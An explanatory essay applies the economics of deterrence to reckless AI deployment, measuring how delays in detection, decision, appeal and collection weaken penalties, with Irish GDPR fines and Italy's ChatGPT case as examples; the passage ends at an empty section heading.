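# Deterring Reckless AI Deployment When Penalties Come Late

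## How penalties deter, and what counts as reckless deployment

Deterrence means discouraging harmful conduct by threatening a sanction. Specific deterrence is the effect of a sanction on the party who suffers it, and general deterrence is the effect of the threat on everyone else. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face such threats when they release a system to the public, a step known as deployment. Testing for longer may reveal faults that would let the system leak private data or help a criminal, but the developer gives up sales in the meantime. A developer that releases early collects those sales at once, and if the system then does damage, regulators may fine the company and victims may sue it, often years after the release.

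The economics of deterrence can help us judge whether such a threat is strong enough to change the decision. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in the 1780s that the profit of a crime urges a person towards it and the pain of the punishment restrains him, and that whichever is stronger determines what he does. *Economics of Criminal Behavior* (Eide, 1997) traces this idea from Bentham to the Chicago economist Gary Becker, who turned it into a formula in 1968.

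### Becker's condition

Becker's essay, which the National Bureau of Economic Research reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, set aside the explanations of crime then current, from inherited traits to family upbringing. It assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than out of anything else he could do with his time and resources. Let Y be the gain from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of being caught and convicted, and U(x) the value the person puts on a sum x. The offence is then worth

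p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Now suppose the person is risk neutral, meaning that he treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 the same as a certain loss of $10. The expression then simplifies to Y − pf, where pf is the expected penalty, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. The threat deters him when the expected penalty exceeds his gain from the offence. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes 1998), a survey of environmental enforcement, gives the same condition for companies. A firm complies if its cost of complying is no larger than the probability of detection times the penalty.

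Even a large penalty has a small expected cost if it is unlikely to be imposed. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of a €1 million fine with a 1% chance of being imposed. The expected loss is €10,000, so a firm that stands to make €50,000 by tracking people unlawfully would go ahead.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fuller version with illustrative figures for India's data protection law. Complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year. Not complying exposes it to a fine of 2.5 billion rupees, the most the law allows for failing to safeguard data, plus a reputational loss of 1 billion. With a 15% chance that a breach happens and the authority detects and punishes it, the expected cost of not complying is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Complying remains the better choice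 until that chance falls below 2.9%.

This result assumes that the authority would impose the maximum fine. If the company instead expects a 5% chance of being fined a tenth of the cap, the expected cost of defecting is 62.5 million rupees, and breaking the law is profitable.

So the detection probability, the chance that a violation is discovered and proved, matters as much as the penalty set in the statute. It is also hard to know from outside. Heyes cites a 1979 US Government Accounting Office study which found that only 3% of the factories and other sources that the Environmental Protection Agency had designated as compliant with air emissions standards actually were. Companies have to guess the probability too, and Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that people respond to the probability and penalty they perceive, whatever the true values are.

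Risk neutrality is a simplifying assumption. Becker showed that if the probability of punishment rises and the penalty falls so that their product stays the same, a risk-neutral offender is deterred as much as before, one who likes risk is deterred more, and one who dislikes risk is deterred less. The studies of ordinary crime that Eide surveyed mostly support the view that a higher probability of punishment deters, and give less support to the view that a harsher punishment does. Those studies concern burglars and other individual offenders, so they are weak evidence about a company with a legal department.

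Becker's condition also treats the choice as yes or no, whereas a developer can usually choose how much testing to do. Heyes analyzes this kind of choice for pollution. A firm that can choose how far to exceed a limit cuts its pollution until the cost of cleaning up one more unit equals the expected penalty it would avoid. Once the firm has decided to break the rule, the size of its violation depends on how quickly the penalty rises with the violation, not on the penalty's overall level. By the same logic, a flat fine for "inadequate testing" would give a developer that plans to skip the last of six months of testing no reason to complete the first five.

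### How large the penalty should be

Becker's condition predicts what a firm will do under a given penalty. Polinsky and Shavell address how large the penalty should be, and say it should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, or h/p. They credit the formula to Bentham and note that many others have observed it since.

Suppose a violation causes $10 million of harm and the authorities catch one violator in five. A $10 million fine then has an expected cost of only $2 million, so every firm that gains more than $2 million will break the rule. Dividing the harm by the probability of being caught gives a fine of $50 million, which raises the expected cost to $10 million, equal to the harm.

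Under that fine, a firm that would gain $8 million holds back and a firm that would gain $12 million goes ahead. Economists regard both outcomes as right because they count the violator's gain as part of social welfare. Counting that gain is the most contestable step in the theory. Becker distinguished between stopping offences and making the punishment fit the crime. To stop offences, the punishment only has to exceed the gain, and the state could then reduce their number almost at will. To fit the crime, the punishment has to equal the harm. Someone who thinks no profit justifies releasing a system likely to kill people wants the penalty tied to the gain, while someone who would weigh accidents against benefits wants it tied to the harm. For most penalties in this field the harm is larger than the gain, so a penalty equal to the harm would also deter. Where the gain is larger, it would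 not.

The formula also suggests that, if only the product of fine and probability matters, the state could save money by cutting enforcement sharply and making the rare fine enormous, since inspectors and courts cost money and a larger fine costs almost nothing. Becker drew this conclusion for risk-neutral offenders, and in Polinsky and Shavell's survey it appears as the rule that the best fine is the highest one possible.

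Arbitrarily high penalties have several problems. Courts make mistakes, and Heyes counts the false prosecution of the innocent among the strongest arguments against such penalties. Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If a court wrongly clears 20% of the guilty firms that come before it and wrongly condemns 10% of the innocent ones, an expected fine of $10 million before errors becomes $8 million for a guilty firm and $1 million for an innocent one. Obeying the law then saves a firm $7 million in expected fines instead of $10 million. People also resent very large fines for modest wrongs. Finally, a fine can't take more than a firm has, which limits how much fines can deter.

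### Two meanings of "reckless"

In law, recklessness depends mainly on what a person knew. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) gave the most common formulation in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a criminal case about threatening messages and free speech: a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregard[s]" a substantial and unjustifiable risk that his conduct will cause harm to another. A person who is unaware of the risk but should be aware of it is only negligent. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, uses a similar idea. Henderson and Twerski (2001), in *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*, hold that recklessness always involves a particular state of mind, though courts may add an objective standard. Some American courts don't require that the defendant actually knew the facts, only that he had reason to know them.

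An organisation can be reckless in this sense. Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained*, a model instruction for California juries, quotes a ruling on a care facility for elderly patients. The ruling held that a jury may treat knowingly breaking staffing rules to cut costs as different in kind from simple negligence.

In the economic sense, a firm is reckless when it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution can be expected to prevent, regardless of what anyone knew. The test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who held that a party breaches its duty when the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. Lawyers use this formula to decide whether conduct was negligent, so economists often call conduct reckless that a court would call negligent. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the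 formula to AI, where B is the cost of safeguards such as content filters and human oversight, and a system's internal risk assessments can supply P and L, which courts otherwise have to guess.

Conduct can be legally reckless even when it is economically efficient. Perry (2024), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, imagines a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and reduce the risk to pedestrians by an amount worth $500. Not slowing down is legally unreasonable. But the passengers are doctors on their way to a hospital, and their late arrival would cost patients $480, so slowing down would cost society $530 to save $500. Perry's point concerns negligence, but it also applies to recklessness if the driver knows the danger to pedestrians and speeds on because he is in a hurry, without thinking of the patients. If the risk is large enough to count as substantial, a court that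 ignores the patients would find that he consciously disregarded an unjustifiable risk, even though slowing down would have cost society more than it saved.

A developer would be reckless in the economic sense alone if it never ran a $1 million test that would have revealed, and let it remove, a 1% chance of a $1 billion harm. The expected harm is $10 million, ten times the cost of the test. If nobody at the company suspected the problem, nobody consciously disregarded it. A court might well find negligence, but it could not find recklessness under the Supreme Court's formulation.

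The difference between the two meanings matters in practice. In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would shield developers of frontier models, the largest and most expensive AI models, from liability for "critical harms" that they did not "intentionally or recklessly cause". The bill does not define "recklessly". Critical harms start at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. They cover harm through weapons such as biological ones, and harm from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify for the shield, a developer would also have to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a transparency report. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supported the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state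 bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

If courts read "reckless" in its usual legal sense, the developer that skipped the $1 million test would owe nothing for a $1 billion catastrophe, provided its paperwork was in order. The bill limits how ignorant a company could remain by requiring its protocol to describe its testing, but it sets no minimum standard for the tests. This discourages companies from looking for dangers, because a company that finds one and releases anyway exposes itself to liability, while a company that never looked stays protected.

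The bill has stalled. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois did enact a different law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that, from 2028, large developers must publish a risk-management framework, file transparency reports before deploying new models and report critical safety incidents.

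The economic sense also has a weakness, because it requires an estimate of the benefits of going ahead. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to argue that AI is so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. The paper argues that it is dangerous to presume companies can accurately predict good outcomes while their lawyers plead that harm was impossible to predict. Perry's doctors are a real consideration, but they are also the first example a developer's lawyer will cite.

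### Fines, damages and the rule of liability

A public authority investigates, imposes fines and keeps the money, while victims sue for damages and receive the money themselves. Polinsky and Shavell explain this division by who holds the information. Victims who know who hurt them have good reason to sue, so private suits work for road accidents and broken contracts. When victims cannot find out who caused the harm, society needs inspectors and prosecutors. Damages usually equal the victim's loss and are not increased to make up for cases that never reach a court, so they fall short of h/p whenever some victims do not sue or cannot prove their case.

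Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product or activity causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Strict liability is simpler to apply because the court only has to measure the harm, whereas in a negligence case it must also decide how much care the firm should have taken. Strict liability also applies to a developer that never ran a test, which gives it a reason to run one.

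*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how "strict" product liability in the United States has moved towards negligence in cases about design and warnings, though truly strict liability remains possible for AI. A draft US Senate bill would let people harmed by AI sue developers for negligence or under strict liability. Its sponsors had not yet formally introduced it when the law firm Barnes & Thornburg summarised it in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

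Under any liability rule, the law can penalize either the harm or the dangerous act. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the authority can fine a shipper for using a substandard tank, or wait for a spill and charge the shipper for the damage. Suppose the tank has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million spill. If the fines are always imposed, a $100,000 fine for the tank deters as much as a $1 million fine for the spill. The fine for the tank is smaller, so more firms can pay it. But the authority must estimate the danger before anything has gone wrong, which is much harder for a new AI system than for a tank.

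### An invented example: release now or test for six months

Suppose a developer has just finished building a new AI system. It can release the system now or test it for six months first. Releasing now would earn $300 million more than waiting, but would add a 10% chance that the system causes $5 billion in harm. Testing would remove that added risk, and the delay would cost only the developer.

The expected harm from releasing now is 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million. The precaution costs $300 million, so skipping it is reckless in the economic sense. Legal recklessness depends on the developer's state of mind. Skipping the precaution is legally reckless if the developer's risk team reported the 10% figure and the chief executive released the system anyway, but probably not if nobody made an estimate.

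Now suppose that the law imposes a penalty equal to the $5 billion harm, and that the penalty always follows the harm immediately. At the time of the decision, the expected penalty is $500 million. That exceeds the $300 million gain from releasing now, so a developer that releases now expects to end up $200 million worse off than one that waits, and the penalty deters it. Any penalty above $3 billion would also deter if it were certain to follow the harm, because 10% of $3 billion equals the gain. The remaining $2 billion makes the penalty match the harm.

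That result depends heavily on how likely the penalty is to follow once the harm has happened. The table lowers that probability and keeps everything else fixed. The last column applies the harm-over-probability rule.

| Chance that the penalty follows the harm | Expected cost of a $5 billion penalty | Net result of releasing now | Penalty needed to restore an expected cost of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
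| 100% | $500 million | −$200 million | $5 billion |
| 80% | $400 million | −$100 million | $6.25 billion |
| 60% | $300 million | $0 | $8.3 billion |
| 50% | $250 million | +$50 million | $10 billion |
| 25% | $125 million | +$175 million | $20 billion |

At 60% the developer is indifferent. Below that, a penalty equal to a $5 billion harm no longer outweighs a $300 million gain.

Even if the penalty is certain, the favourable answer depends on three more assumptions, all doubtful. The first is that the penalty is immediate, whereas a real one may arrive years later, and the decision-maker will discount it for the delay. The second is that the developer can pay $5 billion, which many AI companies could not. The third is that the $300 million stays the same whatever rivals do in those six months.

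Finally, this assumes the developer decides like one person who both collects the gain and bears the loss. Polinsky and Shavell support this as a starting point by arguing that a company that expects to pay for harm will use contracts and supervision to keep its staff from causing it. But a manager's own money rarely covers a penalty of this size, and the executive who approves the release may have collected a bonus and left before the company has to pay the $5 billion.

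## The stages between a harm and a paid penalty

In the invented example, the developer owes the $5 billion penalty as soon as the harm happens. Real penalties are paid only after four delays. Latency is the time from a deployment until its harm appears. Detection lag is the time from the harm until an authority or victim learns its cause. Decision lag is the time from the opening of a case to the ruling that imposes a sanction. Collection lag is the time from that ruling to payment, including appeals.

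Any one of these stages can be long while the others are short, as cases from Ireland's Data Protection Commission show. The commission enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and it leads the EU's cases against companies such as Google and Meta because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

In July 2017 Facebook (now Meta) launched a video uploader that, in combination with two other features, generated digital keys, or tokens, to other people's accounts. Attackers exploited this flaw in September 2018 and got into about 29 million accounts, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024), which fined the company. The latency between the launch and the attack was 14 months. Detection took at most two weeks. The attack began on 14 September, and Facebook reported the breach on 28 September after its security staff noticed an unusual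 rise in video uploads, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*.

One case with a long detection lag involved scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. Outsiders scraped personal data from Meta's services between May 2018 and September 2019. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset* recounts that the commission opened its inquiry on 14 April 2021, a year and a half after the scraping ended, following media reports that the data was available online. The commission ruled 19 months after opening the inquiry, which is quick by its standards.

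The LinkedIn case had a short detection lag and a long decision lag. The French non-profit La Quadrature du Net complained about the company soon after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the inquiry began on 20 August that year, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024). The commission fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, more than six years after the inquiry began.

The time it takes to collect a fine can vary widely, even within one corporate group. In March 2022, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €17 million over a series of data breaches. Meta did not contest the fine, and a court approved it about eight months later, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data watchdog to collect nearly €18m in GDPR-related fines*. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, was fined €225 million in August 2021, appealed, and still had not paid in April 2026.

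An authority can also lose time between learning of a harm and opening a case, and none of the four stages includes this delay. Ireland's health service reported break-ins at its stores of medical records in October and November 2023, but the Data Protection Commission (2026) began its inquiry only in May 2024.

### Late discovery and no discovery

A long detection lag is easy to confuse with a low detection probability, because an authority can't tell a violation it will discover in 2035 from one it will never discover. But they are different threats to a firm. If the authority discovers every violation but takes ten years to do so, every violator pays late. If it discovers half of all violations immediately and never finds the rest, half the violators never pay.

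Setting the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of detection corrects for violators who escape. When violators pay late, the natural correction is to add interest for the years of delay.

The best-known estimate of how many violators escape detection comes from finance. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The paper compares former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed in 2002, with other companies. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, so their existing frauds were more likely to surface. The true share may be lower than a third, since even this scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

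If a harm has a one-in-three chance of leading to a paid penalty, the $5 billion penalty in the invented example would no longer deter the developer. The penalty would have to be $15 billion to restore the original threat.

The comparison is imperfect because fraudsters hide the fraud itself, whereas a $5 billion harm would be hard to miss. But an AI system's part in that harm might go unnoticed. For example, a bank may know that criminals emptied its customers' accounts without knowing which company's system helped them.

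Once a harm comes to light, bringing a case takes time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, reported for 2019 that it took about two years on average to go from opening an investigation to filing a case, and about three years for cases involving financial fraud or misleading company accounts. The decision lag is longer still if the company fights in court instead of settling.

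### The Irish collection record

Few regulators publish enough to measure both the decision lag and the collection lag. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* is an exception, listing the decision date, amount, payment status and usually the inquiry number for 35 entries. As of 20 April 2026, the fines totaled €4.04 billion, of which the commission had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%.

An inquiry's number shows the year and approximate month it opened. IN-18-10-1, one of the two inquiries into the Facebook tokens, dates from October 2018. The year is reliable, but the month can be slightly off. The Data Protection Commission's *Decisions* gives 21 September 2020 as the opening date of the Instagram inquiry, although the inquiry's number indicates July. The table below covers every fine above €100 million and uses exact opening dates where the commission has published them.

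| Case | Fine | Opened | Decided | Decision lag | Unpaid by 20 April 2026 for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook and Instagram services | €390 million | May 2018 | Dec 2022 | 4.6 years | 3.3 years |
| LinkedIn | €310 million | Aug 2018 | Oct 2024 | 6.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Meta, Facebook tokens | €251 million | Oct 2018 | Dec 2024 | 6.2 years | 1.4 years |
| WhatsApp, transparency | €225 million | Dec 2018 | Aug 2021 | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
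| Meta, data transfers to the US | €1.2 billion | Aug 2020 | May 2023 | 2.7 years | 2.9 years |
| Instagram, children's data | €405 million | Sept 2020 | Sept 2022 | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| Meta, scraped data | €265 million | Apr 2021 | Nov 2022 | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| TikTok, children's data | €345 million | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| TikTok, data transfers to China | €530 million | Sept 2021 | Apr 2025 | 3.6 years | 1.0 year |

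These nine fines make up 97% of the total, and all nine were under appeal. The commission took 3.5 years on average to decide them, and by April 2026 they had gone unpaid for another 2.7 years on average. The 2.7 years is a minimum, because all nine were still unpaid. A High Court order caused some of the delay in deciding them by halting the inquiry into transfers to the US for about nine months, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US*.

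The 23 fines below €1 million, mostly on public bodies, small organisations and Irish banks, differed from the larger fines more in payment than in decision time. The commission took about two years to decide the typical small case, against 2.7 years for the typical large one. Some small cases took much longer. In December 2025 the commission fined the University of Limerick €98,000 in an inquiry whose reference number is dated July 2019. Of the 23 small fines, 20 had been paid, two awaited confirmation by a court and one was under appeal.

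The commission had collected only one of its 12 fines above €1 million, Meta's €17 million, which made up about 85% of all the money the commission had ever received. Large fines probably go uncollected for longer because an appeal costs roughly the same whatever the size of the fine. A courier company facing a €15,000 fine would spend more on lawyers than it could save, while the legal bill hardly matters to a company facing a €400 million fine. As a result, the penalties meant to deter the largest companies arrive last.

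In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million over its handling of users' location data between 2018 and February 2020 (Fortune, *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations*, 2026). The commission had announced the inquiry on 4 February 2020, more than six and a half years earlier (Data Protection Commission, 2020). Google responded that it had since updated the policies involved. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that total fines had by then reached about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid. Google went to court in November, and so did the operator of the dating app Tinder, which had been fined €11 million about a month earlier in an inquiry opened in January 2020.

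Appeals do end, however. In June 2026 the High Court upheld TikTok's €530 million fine, 14 months after the regulator's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). The commission does not regard any of its fines as uncollectable (Foxe, *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines*). If it is right, the Irish record is evidence of a very long collection lag rather than a 0.5% chance of paying.

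### Why Irish fines wait for a court

In Ireland, a data protection fine is not payable until a court has confirmed it. A company has 28 days to appeal, and the court hearing the appeal may consider evidence that the company never showed the regulator, under section 142 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (Revised Acts, 2018). If the company doesn't appeal, the Data Protection Commission must still ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, and the court does so unless it sees good reason not to. Once a court confirms the fine, the commission sends a payment notice, which gives the company another 28 days to pay.

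The confirmation step probably reflects the Irish constitution, which reserves the administration of justice to the courts. The government borrowed the idea from existing law, and William Fry's *Breaking Down the General Scheme of Data Protection Bill 2017* compared the wording with the rule for disciplining doctors. In Meta's scraping appeal, Judge Simons of the High Court reasoned that decisions under the data protection law are not final until a court has heard any appeal, so the court could not presume the fine valid in the meantime.

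Delaying payment until a judge has reviewed the case is reasonable, because regulators make mistakes and a company that has to pay €1.2 billion before then may suffer damage that a later refund won't repair. But the delay makes an appeal worthwhile even for a company that expects to lose. In its description of the process, the commission requires full payment within 28 days of the notice and mentions no interest for the years before it. If no interest accrues, a company that appeals has free use of the money during those years.

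The delay affects only the payment. Judge Simons noted that Meta had already stopped the conduct the commission criticised, so the ruling had some effect before Meta paid anything.

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that limits how long the earlier stage can take in privacy cases that cross national borders. From April 2027, the lead regulator will have 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more in complex cases. The Irish cases suggest that these limits will be tight. In the scraping case the commission took 17 months to send its draft decision to the other European regulators, so it would have needed an extension. In the token case it took about six years, far longer than even an extension would allow.

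Consultation among regulators added only three months to the token case, because nobody objected to the draft. When regulators disagree, consultation can take longer and change the fine. The Irish commission's draft decision on WhatsApp in December 2020 proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other regulators objected, the board that settles disputes between them told the commission to recalculate, and the final fine eight months later was €225 million. Some of the delay therefore led to a much larger penalty, though WhatsApp has yet to pay it. Most of the money is held up in the Irish courts, where the EU's new deadlines do not apply.

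### Limitation periods

A limitation period is a deadline after which an authority can no longer impose a sanction, or a victim can no longer sue. Legislators set such deadlines because evidence deteriorates and because people should not have to face an old accusation forever. When the period starts is important for deterrence. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the five-year limit on the SEC's civil penalties for fraud runs from the fraud itself, not from its discovery, so the SEC loses the penalty if it takes six years to discover the fraud.

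A limitation period can turn a long detection lag into a low detection probability, because a harm discovered after the deadline brings no penalty rather than a late one.

The EU is setting time limits on fines under part of its AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. On 12 October 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a consultation on draft rules for its AI Office (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, but six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The rules would cover AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

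The developer in the invented example would fall under these rules if it built both the model and the product. Suppose its violation is complete on the day of release and each delay is as long as in the Irish cases. The harm appears after 14 months, as with the Facebook tokens, and the authority learns of the cause 18 months later, as with the scraped data. That leaves about 2.3 of the original five years to reach a decision, but the large Irish cases took 3.5 years on average. If the five-year limit were fixed, the developer would escape the fine. Under the draft, the first investigative step restarts the five years, so the fine stands even though the decision comes a little over six years after release. If an appeal then lasts the 2.7 years that the Irish fines had already gone unpaid, the developer pays almost nine years after release.

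If nobody connects the harm to the developer for more than five years, there is no investigation to restart the clock, and the ten-year limit never comes into play. The problem would be smaller for a continuing violation. In EU competition law, the clock for a continuing infringement starts when the infringement ends. If the same approach applies here, a company that kept selling an unlawfully untested system could still face a penalty. That argument would be harder to make against a company that released a system, withdrew it after a year and only later turned out to have caused damage.

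### How firms lengthen the delay

Firms have some control over these delays. Judge Anthony Collins of the Irish Court of Appeal recounts in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v The Data Protection Commissioner & Ors* (2025) that Meta asked the High Court in July 2023 to pause its own appeal over the scraped data. Meta wanted to wait for the EU courts to decide a WhatsApp case that raised the same question about calculating fines. The commission opposed a complete pause but accepted that some issues had to wait. The High Court paused the whole appeal in May 2024, and the Court of Appeal overturned the pause in March 2025.

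Meta asked the courts to wait for the WhatsApp case before deciding its own. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Meta Platforms Ireland v Data Protection Commission*, the Court of Appeal estimated that waiting would have added at least ten months at first, and then perhaps 24 or 40 more depending on how the WhatsApp case turned out. Meta lost the argument, but by then the courts had spent 20 months deciding whether to wait. Meta had a respectable reason for its request, since two courts might otherwise have given conflicting answers. This kind of delay is hard to prevent because a company that wants a delay can file the same motion as one that wants the right answer.

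A company can also go to court before it is fined. In 2018, a man complained that he could not get access to his own data in one of Meta's databases. The commission's inquiry led to a preliminary draft decision with fines of up to €430 million. Meta challenged the draft, and the High Court rejected the challenge in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026). By then, eight years after the complaint, there was still no final decision to appeal.

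A firm can lengthen the decision and collection lags by litigating, but to lengthen the detection lag or avoid detection, it has to affect the evidence. It can conceal what it knows, as the chemical company DuPont did with the dangers of a compound used to make Teflon, or keep poor records. In the token case, the commission found that Meta had left required information out of its breach report and had failed to document the facts of the breach properly. These two failures accounted for €11 million of the €251 million in fines. An extra €11 million would do little to deter a company that thought poor records might save it from the other €240 million.

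Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of this incentive for AI. A vendor sells an AI system to a customer, called the deployer, who uses it in its own business. The vendor makes two choices. It chooses how auditable the system is, written t, which covers things like access for outside testers and the completeness of its documentation. It also chooses how much to spend on making the system safer, written e. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system, written m. In the simplest version, the chance of harm is q = θ − e, where θ is the risk with no safety work at all, and the chance that usable evidence of the harm exists is

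p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm),

where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring each contribute to evidence. The vendor's expected penalty is proportional to q × (p + Δ), where Δ stands for inspections that don't depend on the vendor's cooperation.

The deployer buys only if auditability reaches a minimum, such as a certification requirement. More auditability than that costs the vendor money and makes a penalty more likely without bringing in more customers, so the vendor meets the minimum exactly. The vendor may also do less safety work than would be best for society, because it pays for harm only when evidence exists. Burnat and Davidson call this combination proxy compliance.

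In their numerical example, the risk of harm starts at 60%. When switching vendors is expensive, the deployer hardly monitors, since evidence is of little use to a customer who can't easily leave. Usable evidence then exists for about one harm in five, and the vendor's safety work lowers the risk only to 37%. Cheaper switching increases monitoring slightly and lowers the risk to 27%. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero.

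If evidence existed for only one harm in five, the $5 billion penalty in the invented example would be far too weak to deter the developer. A larger fine would help. In the model, it makes the vendor do more safety work but never makes the vendor more auditable, because any extra evidence exposes it to a larger penalty. Burnat and Davidson find that independent audits are the strongest single remedy. Compulsory incident reports also help if they are complete and regulators act on them. Liability that follows from the harm itself helps too, although actual liability law still requires victims to prove what caused their loss.

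These figures are illustrations, and Burnat and Davidson did not estimate them from data. The model also has no passage of time, and evidence either exists or it doesn't, so the model explains a low detection probability better than a long detection lag. Its main result assumes that customers care about auditability only up to the required minimum. If hospitals or banks would pay more for a system they could inspect, a vendor might exceed the minimum to win them. Burnat and Davidson also warn that an auditor and the company it audits may both prefer the appearance of rigour, in which case an audit adds paperwork and very little evidence.

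## How long sanctions have taken in AI cases

Most of the large Irish fines are for how social networks handled personal data. Cases about AI products are fewer and newer. The best documented one began in Italy and concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took ten days to issue an order that shut the service off in Italy and more than nineteen months to issue a fine over much the same conduct.

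### ChatGPT in Italy: the fast order

OpenAI first released ChatGPT as a "research preview", then began selling a subscription in February 2023. On 20 March, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards, according to the decision that later imposed the fine, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante learned of the bug from press reports.

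On 30 March the Garante's president barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the bug, the Garante suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and had not told people it was doing so. It also objected that nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI offered the service only to people above that age.

On 11 April the Garante offered to lift the block if OpenAI met certain conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met those seven, and ChatGPT returned the same day, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). Within 29 days of the block, the company had published a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, given people a form for objecting to that use, and started asking new users for their date of birth.

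Some of these changes were weak. The age check relied on whatever date the user typed in. The Garante had also asked for a way to correct false statements about real people. OpenAI replied that it was still researching the problem and that people could write to it in the meantime.

Two conditions had later deadlines. One required OpenAI to run a public information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with the content agreed with the Garante in advance. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and some printed notices without agreeing any of it with the Garante, which objected three days later. ChatGPT was already back online, so the Garante had less leverage, although it had reserved the right to act urgently again.

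### ChatGPT in Italy: the slow fine

The investigation that led to the fine ran alongside these exchanges. The Garante sent OpenAI questions on 4 April and 6 October 2023, brought formal charges on 26 January 2024, held a hearing on 11 April and decided on 2 November. Most of these dates come from the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal.

OpenAI took 45 days to answer each of the Garante's two sets of questions and another 45 to file its written defence. These replies accounted for 135 of the 593 days between the bug and the fine, less than a quarter of the delay. The Garante took 140 days after the first answers to send its next questions, and almost seven months after the hearing to issue its decision.

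The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It said the amount reflected the company's cooperative attitude (Garante, 2024). SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and put it at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy. That implies Italian revenue of a little over €750,000, so the four-week block can't have cost OpenAI much in lost Italian sales. OpenAI still changed the product in response to the block.

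OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the campaign. In March 2025 the court also suspended the €15 million fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. The guarantee protects the state if OpenAI runs out of money, but OpenAI keeps the €15 million in the meantime and pays only a fee for the guarantee.

On 18 March 2026, two days short of three years after the bug, the court annulled the whole decision and declared the guarantee void. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, which concerned who had the right to decide, and did not consider whether the company had broken the law.

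Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is, while a company without one can face every national authority separately. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised that subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante brought its charges.

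The Garante sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The court rejected this division, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority when a company acquires an EU base, unless an authority has already reached a final decision. The Garante had opened its case lawfully, but the court found that it should have handed over the whole case in February 2024.

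### Whether anyone can still punish the launch

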